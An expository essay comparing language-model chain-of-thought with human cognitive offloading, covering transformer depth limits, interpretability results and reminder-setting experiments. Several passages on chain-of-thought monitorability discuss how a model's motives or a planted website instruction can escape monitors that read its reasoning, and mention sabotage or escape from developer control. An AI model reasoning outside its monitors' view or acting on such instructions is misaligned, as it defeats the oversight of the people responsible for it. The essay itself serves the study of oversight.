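# When language models reason in visible text and when they reason internally

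## Written reasoning, internal reasoning and the comparison with human note-taking

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can answer a question in two ways. It can do all the work as arithmetic inside its network, so that the first thing it writes is the answer, or it can write intermediate steps as ordinary text and build later steps on earlier ones. Most current systems do some of both. People have a similar choice when they add up a bill in their heads or on paper, and psychologists have studied when people choose to write things down and how this affects their memory. The people who oversee AI systems can read text much more easily than they can read a network, so they mostly cannot check reasoning that stays inside it.

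### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026), a University of Edinburgh explainer, describes its task as assigning probabilities to what might come next. The network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer first uses an operation called attention to pull in information from earlier positions, giving more weight to the ones that matter for the current position. The layer then transforms the result with further arithmetic. The numbers produced at each stage are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

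A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

In a standard transformer, information moves only up, from lower layers to higher ones, and along, from earlier positions to later ones. A result that first appears in layer 40 can reach layer 41 at a later position, but it can reach layer 3 only if the model writes it out, because each written token enters at the bottom of the stack, where every layer can work on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the large AI developers, rests much of its case on this constraint. Any long enough chain of steps, where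 each step needs the one before, has to pass through the written text at some point. The length required depends on the depth of the network, and some newer designs loosen the constraint. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so a result can return to earlier layers without becoming text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly such a model, according to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

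### One sum by both routes

A language model that answers 36 + 59 at once must reach 95 without writing out any steps. The AI developer Anthropic traced how its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, and described the result in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) and, in full technical detail, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly. The first path places the sum in the nineties and the second gives a last digit of 5, so the answer is 95. Schools don't teach addition this way. *A geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes another parallel scheme. For 6 + 8, the network separately computes the remainder of the sum on division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, and the remainders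 together determine the answer.

Internal reasoning can also happen in steps. Anthropic found that when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates a representation of Texas and then uses it to get to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas representation for California, the output changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model uses the middle step to produce its answer. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on these mechanisms, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this implicit reasoning and refer to written reasoning as explicit reasoning.

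When a model adds 36 + 59 in writing, it produces something like "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so 95". When it reaches the tens column, the carried 1 is already a token in the text, so attention can retrieve it. Pan and colleagues describe studies that found components specialised for this retrieval. In a counting task, for instance, an "iteration head" attends to the token for step 4 while the model writes step 5. The model doesn't need to write out the steps for a sum as small as 36 + 59, but it would have to for a long enough multiplication.

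If someone asks Claude afterwards how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such a guide. Claude's explanation cannot have helped produce the answer, because it came afterwards. Steps written before the answer may have helped, but the network may already hold 95 in its activations when it writes the first step. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chain of thought "as computation", where the steps help produce the answer, from chain of thought "as rationalisation", where they do not. Researchers have built various tests to tell the two apart.

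### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a model writes between the question and its answer. "Scratchpad" means nearly the same thing but usually suggests a separate area for rough work. *Galactica* (2022), which introduced a language model for science, describes an early version in which a special token marks off a stretch of text as working memory. The paper also points out that much of the step-by-step working on the internet leaves out steps that the writer did mentally, so a model that learns to imitate it is learning from text with some of the reasoning missing.

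At first, people prompted models to write chains of thought. A reasoning model writes one without being asked, because developers have trained it to, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. The basic method grades only the final answer. But attempts that break a problem into parts, check a result or go back after a mistake reach the right answer more often, so training strengthens those habits and the text gets longer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) dates the company's first convincing results to a research project in mid-2023.

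Korbak and colleagues write that training which rewards a model's answer treats its chain of thought much like activations, as a means to that answer. The text can therefore contain things that a polished reply would not, such as a plan to cheat. *State over Tokens* (2025) goes further and argues that reasoning tokens are stored computational state and should not be read as a narrative of thought, because their meaning to a human reader may be incidental to what they do for the network. That is possible in principle, but Korbak and colleagues argue that models learn from human text to use words roughly as people do, and that today's chains of thought are readable by default. Neither argument shows how much of the relevant reasoning appears in the text.

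The text a user sees may also differ from the raw trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the internal activations, the raw trace, a summary the provider releases instead of the trace, and the explanation in the final reply. A summary can omit the hesitation and backtracking that an overseer would most want to see.

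### Storing outside the head and computing outside it

Working a problem out on paper is an example of what psychologists call cognitive offloading. In an influential review, *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define it as taking "physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" in order to reduce mental demand. Setting a phone reminder counts, and so does tilting your head to look at a rotated picture, even though that stores no information. Risko and Gilbert examine what triggers offloading and how it affects cognition. They explain the trigger partly by metacognition, in that people judge how well they would do unaided and act on that judgement.

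The definition covers both storing information externally and using a tool to process it. Gizmodo Australia's report on the review gives an example of each: a person writing an appointment in a calendar and an accountant using a calculator. Some psychologists limit the term to storage. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading*, a later review about memory for past information, defines it by the reduction of memory demand alone. But even storage can change a task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) cites the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's point that a list turns the problem of recalling something into the problem of finding and recognising it.

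A model's chain of thought resembles long addition on paper, where the page stores the carried 1 and the person does each small sum in their head. A model that writes a short program and runs it is closer to an accountant using a calculator. But writing also gives a model more computation, because each token it writes brings another forward pass. A person can think for longer without writing anything down, whereas an ordinary transformer gets more sequential steps only by writing more tokens.

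Papers differ on which part of a model corresponds to a human note-taker's head. *Galactica* treats the text as an external working memory for the network. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), which applies the offloading idea to agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), treats the text in the model's context as the agent's own working memory. On that view, offloading begins only when the agent saves a checkpoint to a separate store and clears the material from its context. Both views are reasonable, but a chain of thought counts as external on the first and internal on the second. The *Galactica* view is more useful for asking what overseers can see, because it puts the line between activations and text.

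*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave models automatic notes, modelled on human offloading, that restated the current state and the earlier moves at every turn. The notes made no significant difference on a test of working memory, which the study attributes to the history already being in the context. They seemed to help more on a card-sorting test, where the player has to infer a hidden rule and the notes recorded the current guess. The best result there just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052), so it is weak evidence at most. It is still consistent with how attention works, because a model gains little from copying what it can already attend to but may gain from writing down a conclusion that is not yet in the context.

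### Where the comparison is weak

Research on human note-taking is largely about how people decide whether to trust their memory or write something down. Models learn to write out their reasoning in training, which doesn't require them to judge their own abilities first. Whether they have developed something like that judgement anyway is an empirical question, and the length of a chain of thought doesn't answer it. Often the user or developer makes the choice instead, by switching a reasoning mode on or off. The title of OpenAI's March 2026 research, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, gives another reason for caution, since a person with little control over how they wrote things down would be a poor example of strategic note-taking.

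Another difference is that people think silently by default, and writing takes extra physical effort. A model's only output is text, which it produces without physical effort, but each token uses computing time, money and room in the context. So a finding that people offload less when writing is laborious has no direct counterpart in models, although a length penalty during training might have a similar effect.

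If you write down a subtotal and forget how you got it, the paper gives you only the number. But when a model writes "15", later passes can attend to the activations at that position, which can hold far more information than the word does. In Anthropic's work on rhyming verse, representations of candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line of a couplet. Claude then wrote the line to lead up to the planned word, though the plan itself was nowhere in the text. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". A model therefore never works from its notes alone, and an overseer who reads them has less information than the model does.

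### What overseers want from the text

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor that does this checking can be a person, but according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typically an AI model that reviews another model's actions and reasoning text. If the monitor flags something, the developer can block the action or send it to a human.

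AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things that overseers can inspect: chains of thought, activations, actions, and messages between agents. Actions show what a system did but often not what it was about to do. Activations are hard to interpret; in 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Chains of thought can be read directly in English, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read them do better in practical settings than monitors that see only actions.

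But people may want a chain of thought to show two different things. One is the calculation that led from the question to the answer. The other is why the model preferred that answer, or what it was trying to achieve with an action. Sometimes a chain of thought shows both. Korbak and colleagues quote a model that writes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which reveals both the transfer and the malicious instruction behind it. A chain of thought could also describe the transfer correctly, including the amount and account number, without mentioning the website. Similarly, a shopkeeper's rough sums show how the shopkeeper got to the total but may not show why one customer got a discount.

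The architectural argument gives much better support to the claim that long calculations will appear in the written reasoning than to the claim that motives will. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a *necessity* to think out loud, where the model cannot do the task otherwise, from a mere *propensity* to do so. Long calculations fall under necessity, but a motive might require no calculation, only a small influence on the choice at one point. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a medical diagnosis in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. The model may have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing before it can reach an answer, while the patient's age affects the answer within a single forward pass and never appears in the text. They found real cases in which the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis but the chain of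 thought almost never mentioned it.

The most severe risks may be an exception. Korbak and colleagues think that sabotage, or an escape from the developer's control, would probably require planning that a model has to write out, though they leave open whether this holds for the worst harms in general. Bürger and colleagues similarly guess that a motive should become visible once the model has to spend many passes in a row on it. That rule seems about right to me for elaborate schemes, but too simple for small biases. It also depends on what models cannot do silently, which is changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better text prediction and some architecture changes both improve reasoning without written steps.

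## When people use notes instead of memory

To test Risko and Gilbert's idea that people offload when they doubt their unaided ability, psychologists need a task in which making notes is optional and easy to count. They also need to know how well each person does without notes, because someone who makes many may have a bad memory. Most of the evidence comes from two tasks, one with numbered circles on a screen and the other with spoken letters.

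### More to remember, more notes

Sam Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, introduced the circle task in 2015. In each round, participants drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, except for one or three that they are told to drag somewhere else (number 3 to the top, say). They can keep the instruction in mind, or they can move circle 3 near the top edge before they start, so that its position reminds them when its turn comes.

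In the original experiment, people set many more reminders with three special circles than with one, and more when a pop-up arithmetic question interrupted the round. They also made more mistakes in those conditions when they had to rely on memory. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research that followed.

A round lasts only seconds, so Gilbert tested whether performance on the task was related to remembering everyday plans, such as a dentist's appointment. Participants could earn small bonuses for visiting a web page two, five and seven days later. People who had done better with the circles remembered more of the visits. The correlation was small, but larger than for the more traditional memory tests in the same study.

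Risko and Dunn introduced the letter task, also in 2015. Participants hear a list of two to ten letters, one per second, and then type the letters in order. They know the length of the list in advance, and in one condition they have a pencil and paper. Risko and Dunn found that people wrote more as the lists got longer. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, repeated the task with 158 students:

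| Letters in the list | Lists written down, when allowed | Accuracy with paper available | Accuracy from memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 99% | 97% |
| 4 | 37% | 91% | 92% |
| 6 | 78% | 85% | 35% |
| 8 | 94% | 80% | 7% |
| 10 | 97% | 68% | 1% |

The share of lists that students wrote down rose most between four and six letters, which is also where memory fails. It makes sense to take notes at that point, but the students also wrote down about a quarter of the two-letter lists, which hardly anyone forgets.

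If people take notes because they need to, those with worse memories should also write more than those with better ones. The evidence for this is weak. Risko and Dunn found such a correlation, but Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, did not when they repeated the experiment with 114 people, having fixed their methods and analysis before collecting data. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist expected memory to matter only for lists of medium length, since almost everyone can remember two letters and almost nobody can remember ten. They found a significant correlation only at six letters (r = −0.20, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none). But the correlations at eight and ten letters were nearly as large (−0.18 and −0.16), and missed only the stricter threshold that the researchers used because they ran five tests. So the length of the list predicts writing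 far better than the person's memory does.

### What a note costs

People make fewer notes when making them takes more time or effort. In *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, Chiu and Gilbert (2023) used a version of the circle task with two, four or six special circles. In the laborious condition, a window popped up after each reminder and the participant had to click it shut five times. With six special circles, this reduced the share for which people set reminders from 84% to 38%. Their accuracy also fell, so they were accepting more mistakes to avoid the clicking.

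The clicks reduced reminder-setting least when there were only two special circles. Chiu and Gilbert had expected the largest drop there, because reminders are hardly necessary with so few circles. The result is hard to interpret because setting reminders took ten clicks for two circles and thirty for six. In a second experiment, they required fifteen clicks for the first reminder in each round and none for the rest. Reminder-setting then fell by 21 percentage points with two special circles, 34 with four and 23 with six.

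Their explanation is that people give the most weight to the effort of setting reminders when they are unsure which strategy is better. With two circles they are confident that they don't need reminders, and with six they are confident that they do, so a few clicks affect their choice less. This explanation is reasonable and would also fit the letter task. But each experiment had only 52 participants, and Chiu and Gilbert had not planned the analysis that showed the peak in the middle (p = 0.04). The general finding that effort reduces reminder-setting is much more secure, since it appeared at every load in both experiments.

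Delay has a similar effect. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist describe an experiment by Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) in which participants copied a coloured pattern from a window that they could reopen as often as they liked. When the researchers delayed each opening, people looked less often, tried to remember more at a time, and did worse on the task.

All of these tasks use the outside world to store something, but Weis and Wiese studied one in which it does some of the processing. Participants had to decide whether two patterns, shown at different angles, were the same. They could rotate one pattern mentally or turn a physical knob that rotated it on the screen. People used the knob less when told to prioritize speed and more when told to prioritize accuracy, and each change helped them with that goal. So whether people compute externally depends on their goal as well as on how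 hard the task is.

How hard the task seems may matter more than how hard it is. Dunn and Risko asked people to read text that was sometimes tilted, and counted how often they tilted their heads to match. They tilted their heads more in the condition they perceived as harder, which was not necessarily the harder one.

### How many reminders are too many?

To test whether people use reminders well, researchers need to attach a penalty to using them, not just count them. Gilbert, Bird and others did this in 2020 with the optimal reminders task, which *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (Engeler and Gilbert, 2020) describes in full. Each round has 25 circles, ten of them special. A special circle first appears in the colour of the edge where it belongs, then fades to yellow like the others after two seconds. People have to keep several of these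 edges in mind at once, so few can remember them all.

In some rounds participants must use memory, and in others they must set reminders. These rounds measure how accurate each person is with each strategy. In the remaining rounds, participants choose a strategy. Each special circle they get right earns 10 points if they used memory and between 1 and 9 points if they used reminders. The value with reminders changes from round to round.

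Suppose someone gets 55% of the special circles right from memory and 100% with reminders. Memory then earns them 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 points per circle on average. If reminders pay 5 points, memory is the better choice. If reminders pay 6, reminders are. The break-even price is 5.5 points, and researchers call this the optimal indifference point:

optimal indifference point = 10 × (accuracy from memory) ÷ (accuracy with reminders) = 10 × 0.55 ÷ 1.00 = 5.5

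The *actual* indifference point is the point value at which the person is equally likely to choose either strategy. Researchers estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the person's choices across the nine values. The reminder bias is the optimal point minus the actual one. If the person in the example starts to prefer reminders at 4 points, their bias is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. They will choose reminders at 5 points a circle even though their memory would have earned them 5.5. A negative bias would mean they relied on memory when reminders would have earned more.

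The measure distinguishes people who overuse reminders from people who need them, because each person has their own optimal point. Someone who always chooses reminders at 6 points or more could be using too many if their memory is good, or too few if it is poor.

On average, people use too many reminders. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (Boldt, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent sample, 600 people tested online. Their accuracy was 59% from memory and 96% with reminders, which puts the optimal point at about 6.2. The average bias toward reminders was 0.52 points, compared with 1.16 in Engeler and Gilbert's control group. People do adjust to their own needs, since those who gain more from reminders tend to accept fewer points to use them (r = 0.36 in the 2025 sample).

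### Confidence and ability

Participants in these experiments usually expect to remember less than they do, and choosing too many reminders is a reasonable mistake for someone who underestimates their memory. But even if less confident people set more reminders, low confidence may not be the cause. They may be right that their memories are worse, and that difference in ability could explain the extra reminders. People could also learn from experience which situations call for a reminder, without assessing their own memory at all.

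Gilbert tried to separate these possibilities in another study from 2015. Participants first did the circle task from memory and predicted how well they would do. Then they did it again with reminders allowed. Their accuracy in the first phase predicted how many reminders they set in the second, and their confidence predicted it independently. In one of the experiments, confidence was unrelated to accuracy (r = −0.01) but still predicted how many reminders participants set.

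In that study the experimenter explained how to set a reminder, which rarely happens in daily life. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, therefore gave the explanation to only about half of their 363 participants. The others had to come up with the idea themselves. To show that the circles could be moved, the researchers told everyone that they needed "charging" by dragging them over a battery. The uninstructed group set reminders for 39% of the special circles and the instructed group for 53%. In both groups, less confident people set more reminders, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The link was, if anything, stronger in the uninstructed group, where a person one standard deviation less confident set 0.38 standard deviations more reminders, compared with 0.21 in the instructed group.

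Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, found the same pattern with a different kind of memory. Participants studied pairs of words, half related and easy to learn, half unrelated and hard. They could save up to half of each list to the computer. In the first experiment they saved 75% of the hard pairs and 15% of the easy ones. In the test, they saw the first word of a pair and had to type the second. A correct answer earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. On some trials they could give up 3 points for help, and if they had saved the pair, the computer showed them the first two letters of the second word.

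Let *p* be the chance of recalling the word unaided, and *h* the amount by which the hint raises that chance.

- Without the hint, the expected score is 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 20.
- With the hint, it is 40(*p* + *h*) − 20 − 3.

The difference is 40*h* − 3, so the hint is worth taking if it raises the chance of success by more than 7.5 percentage points. The unaided chance *p* cancels out, so in this game a weak memory is a reason to ask for help only if the person also thinks that a hint helps more when memory is weak. Hu, Luo and Fleming compared models in which the expected benefit of a hint stayed constant, rose with memory strength, or fell with it. The last kind fitted people's choices best in all four experiments.

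In three of those experiments, participants also rated their confidence. Less confident people asked for help more often, even after the researchers controlled for how much people could recall unaided (r = −0.66, −0.51 and −0.43). The groups were small (27, 40 and 40 people), but the result was in the same direction each time. Confidence accounted for between 39% and 66% of the effect of memory ability on asking for help, so a good part of the reason people with poor memories ask for help is that they believe their memories are poor.

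These results are still correlations. The best evidence that confidence causes people to set fewer reminders comes from an experiment by Gilbert, Bird and others, in the 2020 paper that introduced the optimal reminders task. They gave participants easy or hard practice rounds, and described the same level of performance either warmly ("excellent work!") or critically ("room for improvement"). Easy practice and warm feedback made people more confident without making them more accurate, and the more confident they became, the less they relied on reminders.

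Young children often know that their memory will fail but don't act on it. Redshaw and others gave the circle task to children aged about 7 to 13. Those under nine correctly predicted that they would forget more with three items than with one, but set reminders equally often for both. Children over eleven behaved like adults. Psychologists call judging your own memory metacognitive monitoring, and acting on that judgment metacognitive control. The gap between the two seems to depend on the task, because Bulley and others found that in a simpler game even four-year-olds set more reminders when they had more to remember, once someone had shown them how.

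### Experiments in which confidence made no difference

If underconfidence causes the reminder bias, correcting it should reduce the bias. Engeler and Gilbert tested this with 116 people. Half of them predicted their score before each forced round and learned afterwards how far off they had been. The control group underestimated their memory by about 15 percentage points, while the trained group was off by less than one percentage point on average. But the training did not reduce the reminder bias, which was 1.64 points in the trained group and 1.16 in the control group.

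Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020), in *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, changed people's beliefs more directly, by giving them false feedback. They gave 159 students three memory tests. After each test, they told one group that they had done worse than nearly 80% of other students and another that they had done better than nearly 80%. A control group got no feedback. The students believed the feedback and adjusted their predictions for the next test to match. The next test was the pattern-copying task, where looking back at the original more often counts as more offloading. The group told they had done badly opened the window showing the original an average of 5.4 times per pattern, and the group told they had done well opened it 5.1 times, a difference well within chance.

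The two groups of students had behaved almost the same way, but they described their strategies differently. When the researchers asked, 77% of those with bad news said they had mostly looked rather than memorised, against 45% of those with good news. They seem to have inferred what they had done from what they now believed about their memories. Counting notes or glances is therefore a more reliable way to learn how people offload than asking them.

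Grinschgl and her colleagues think the effect was missing because a general belief about one's memory differs from the experience of doing a particular task. Their students had formed a belief from other tests. In the studies where confidence did predict offloading, people had usually practised the task itself, or seen the material, before rating their confidence. This would also explain why warm and critical feedback worked for Gilbert, Bird and others, who gave it during practice on the circle task. It doesn't explain Engeler and Gilbert's result, because their training took place on the task itself.

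The third contrary result is from the letter task. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist asked their 158 students how accurate they expected to be, how much effort it had been to write the letters down, and how motivated they had been to get them right. Only motivation predicted how often they wrote the letters down. The coefficient for confidence was small, had the opposite sign from the one expected, and could easily have been due to chance (0.10, p = 0.23). The researchers mention that Richmond and others also found no effect of confidence with a shorter version of the task.

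But the question about confidence may have been the wrong one. The students answered it just before a set of trials in which they could use paper, so a student who planned to write everything down had good reason to expect a high score. In Boldt and Gilbert's experiment, low confidence in unaided memory went with more reminders, but so did high confidence about the phase in which reminders were available. If both effects were present among the students, they could have cancelled out. The students also gave a single rating for lists of every length, although hardly anyone needed paper for two letters and nearly everyone used it for ten.

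So the letter-task result is weak evidence against a role for confidence. The training experiment is stronger evidence, at least against the idea that underconfidence explains the whole bias.

### Why accurate people still set too many reminders

Engeler and Gilbert's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the bias underconfidence could explain. The average control participant got 50% of the special circles right from memory and 96% with reminders, so the optimal indifference point was 5.2. But participants expected to get only about 36% and 90%. Someone who believed that and wanted only to maximise points would switch to reminders at about 3.9. Underconfidence alone would therefore produce a bias of about 1.3 points, close to the 1.16 that Engeler and Gilbert observed.

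In the control group, mistaken beliefs are enough to explain the whole bias. But the same calculation gives a bias of about zero for the trained group, whose beliefs were accurate, and that group's actual bias was 1.64. Something other than mistaken beliefs can therefore produce a bias of the full size, though we can't conclude much about individuals from group averages.

Other results also suggest that underconfidence doesn't fully explain why people use too many reminders. Gilbert, Bird and others made one group significantly overconfident by combining easy practice with warm feedback. People who overrate their memory should use too few reminders, but this group still used too many. In the 600-person sample, more underconfident people did have a larger reminder bias, but the correlation was only 0.2, so underconfidence accounted for about 4% of the variation in the bias.

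People probably rely on reminders too much partly because remembering is tiring and they would rather avoid it. Sachdeva and Gilbert tested this by paying people for points. If people choose reminders only because they misjudge their memory, payment should make no difference, since they already think they are choosing the best strategy. If they are also avoiding effort, payment should make the effort more worthwhile. The review by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues reports that payment reduced the bias but did not remove it. Engeler and Gilbert had paid their participants a fixed sum, which may be one reason the training made so little difference.

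People may also use reminders because they dislike uncertainty. Reminders give a nearly guaranteed result and memory does not, and Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*, point out that people generally prefer a sure gain to a gamble with a somewhat higher average. Most would take a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. With losses, people tend to gamble rather than accept a sure loss. So the researchers made a version of the optimal reminders task in which every outcome was ten points lower. People now lost nothing for a circle they remembered unaided, 10 points for one they forgot, and between 1 and 9 points for one they remembered with a reminder. The choice is mathematically identical, but people used fewer reminders and came closer to the optimal strategy. Effort avoidance alone would not predict this change, because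 the effort is the same in both versions.

Habit also affects whether people use notes. In an experiment by Scarampi and Gilbert, participants who first had to use either reminders or memory tended to stick with the same method when they could later choose freely. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist saw the same thing in the letter task, where half of the students had practised on lists of two to six letters and half on lists of six to ten. In the main experiment, 24% of those who had practised on the longer lists wrote down every list, compared with 6% of the others. The extra writing was nearly all on lists of two and four letters, where it was least useful. It accounts for much of the odd figure for two-letter lists, which the students who had practised on longer lists wrote down about a third of the time and the others about an eighth. Judging by the students' ratings of effort, practice had not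 made writing feel any easier.

Habits of not offloading also persist. Patrick and others trained people on a copying task with a delay before each look at the original. After the researchers removed the delay, those people still looked less often than others did.

Gilbert's value-based model of offloading, published in 2024, brings several of these findings together. It treats the decision as a comparison of costs and benefits. Memory has limited room, so keeping one thing in mind makes it harder to keep another, and economists would call this an opportunity cost. A note avoids that cost but takes a little time and effort to make. In simplified form, a person makes a note when

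value × (chance of remembering with the note) − cost of making it

is greater than

value × (chance of remembering without it) − cost of keeping it in mind.

People make more notes when they have more to remember, because they are less likely to remember each item unaided and keeping it in mind takes more effort. They make fewer when each note takes extra clicks. The difference between the chances of remembering with and without a note matters more for valuable items, and Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert found that people prefer to offload high-value items. People have to estimate their chance of remembering unaided, so their confidence in their memory also affects whether they make a note.

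On this account, part of the reminder bias may not be a mistake. The optimal indifference point is calculated only from points, but a participant may willingly give up a point per circle to have an easier half hour, particularly if their pay doesn't depend on the score. However, when Gilbert, Bird and others told a group of participants which strategy would probably earn them more, the bias disappeared. This is evidence against the interpretation, because people who were choosing comfort over points should have ignored the advice, unless they took it as an instruction.

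Habit is harder to explain, because the model assumes that people weigh up each case afresh. Weis and Kunde suggest that sticking to one strategy saves the effort of deciding and switching. That effort could be added to the model as another factor, but a model that can add a factor for each new finding becomes difficult to refute. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist also failed to confirm one of the model's direct predictions, that people who find writing more effortful will write less. They had only one overall effort rating per person, so a finer measurement might still find the effect.

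### Which of this to test in language models

The human experiments suggest four things to vary in a language model: memory load, the penalty for writing, the model's judgment of its own ability, and habit. They also suggest measuring accuracy separately with and without written steps, because it takes both figures to tell whether a model that writes a lot needs the text or is overusing it.

To test the effect of load, researchers can check whether a model writes more as problems get harder, and whether the increase comes where its accuracy without writing begins to fall, as it did for people between four and six letters. They could discourage writing with a penalty for each token. If Chiu and Gilbert are right about the middle loads, a modest penalty should have the most effect on problems of intermediate difficulty, and little on those that are trivial or hopeless without written steps.

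Judged ability needs the most careful testing, since training alone could make a model write more on hard problems. A test equivalent to Gilbert's experiments would get the model to predict how well it would do *without* writing, then check whether that prediction explains how much it writes after controlling for its real unaided accuracy. Asking how well it expects to do in general would repeat the likely mistake in the letter task. An accurate prediction would not be enough, because a model could resemble the seven-year-olds, who knew when they would forget but didn't use that knowledge when setting reminders.

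When a choice to write something down looks like judgement, the main alternative explanation is habit. People who had practised on long lists went on to write down even pairs of letters. A model trained mostly on problems that need long working might likewise write out the steps for 36 + 59. Comparing models that differ only in earlier training, or prompts that differ only in earlier content, would test this.

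## What a model can compute before it writes a token

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time, 64 times. The obvious way to find the final order is to update the row after each swap. This takes 64 steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. A computation's serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

Someone with plenty of helpers could finish sooner, because two consecutive swaps can be combined into one rearrangement. Swapping the first and second cups, then the second and third, turns A B C D E into B A C D E and then B C A D E. The combined rearrangement moves the first cup to third place and the next two cups one place left. A helper can work this out without knowing the cups' current order, so 32 helpers can each combine one pair of consecutive swaps at the same time. Sixteen helpers then combine those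 results in pairs, followed by eight, four, two and one. After 6 rounds, a single rearrangement is left, and it gives the final order. The helpers still make 63 combinations in total, but the serial depth falls from 64 to 6.

Doubling the list adds one round to this method, so 128 swaps take 7 rounds and a million take 20. No known method keeps the number of rounds fixed as the list grows.

### Layers as rounds

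A transformer works like the team of helpers, with each position in the text as a helper and each layer as a round. All positions in a layer compute at the same time, using the results of the layer below. A longer prompt therefore adds helpers but not rounds. A model with enough layers could use the six-round method on 64 swaps if it had learned to, but for any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long for the method.

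Models sometimes run out of layers on much shorter problems. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to find Texas early enough to leave some layers for finding Austin. Pan and colleagues describe a study of such two-step questions in which many answers were wrong because the model found the middle fact too late. The researchers corrected some of these answers by copying the late result back into an earlier layer and running the rest of the network again.

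Writing does the same thing without any intervention inside the model, since each token a model writes enters at the first layer. If the model writes "B A C D E" after the first swap, the next pass only has to look up that order, look up the second swap and apply it. This takes a few layers and is no harder for the 64th swap than for the second. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing a result down as resetting its depth to zero. The six-round method would not reduce the amount a model has to write, because its first round alone produces 32 results and each would need its own text.

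He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on nearly the same puzzle. Each item in their lists was a random rearrangement of five objects, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that wrote the running order after each item were right every time, on lists of up to 128 items. Models that had to answer at once could follow only the beginning of a long list:

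| Layers | Items the model could follow without writing |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

The models followed several items per layer, so they must have been combining some of them in parallel. The eight-layer model got 89% of 64-item lists right, so a small network trained for the puzzle can solve most lists of this length. But when He and colleagues gave the puzzle to the much larger Qwen3-32B in ordinary words, it got at most 3% right without its chain of thought, even on lists of 4 to 16 items. Guessing gives 1.7%. The number of layers limits what a model could do in one pass, and its training determines how much of that it can do.

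Training can also fail to find a shortcut that the architecture allows. A four-layer model that can follow 30 items should be able to write only some of the orders, such as every second one, and work out the rest internally. But models trained to skip orders this way did no better than chance, and only those that wrote every order solved the puzzle.

### The theorems

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that split into a fixed number of parallel rounds. Writing a few steps first barely expands what it can solve. If it can write about as many steps as the input has items, it can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the shuffling of five cups, which have 120 possible orders. With enough further steps, it can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

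To state this exactly, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal has to pass through, one after another, on its way to the output. All the circuits below have polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the length of the input.

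| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, fixed depth | Adding two long numbers |
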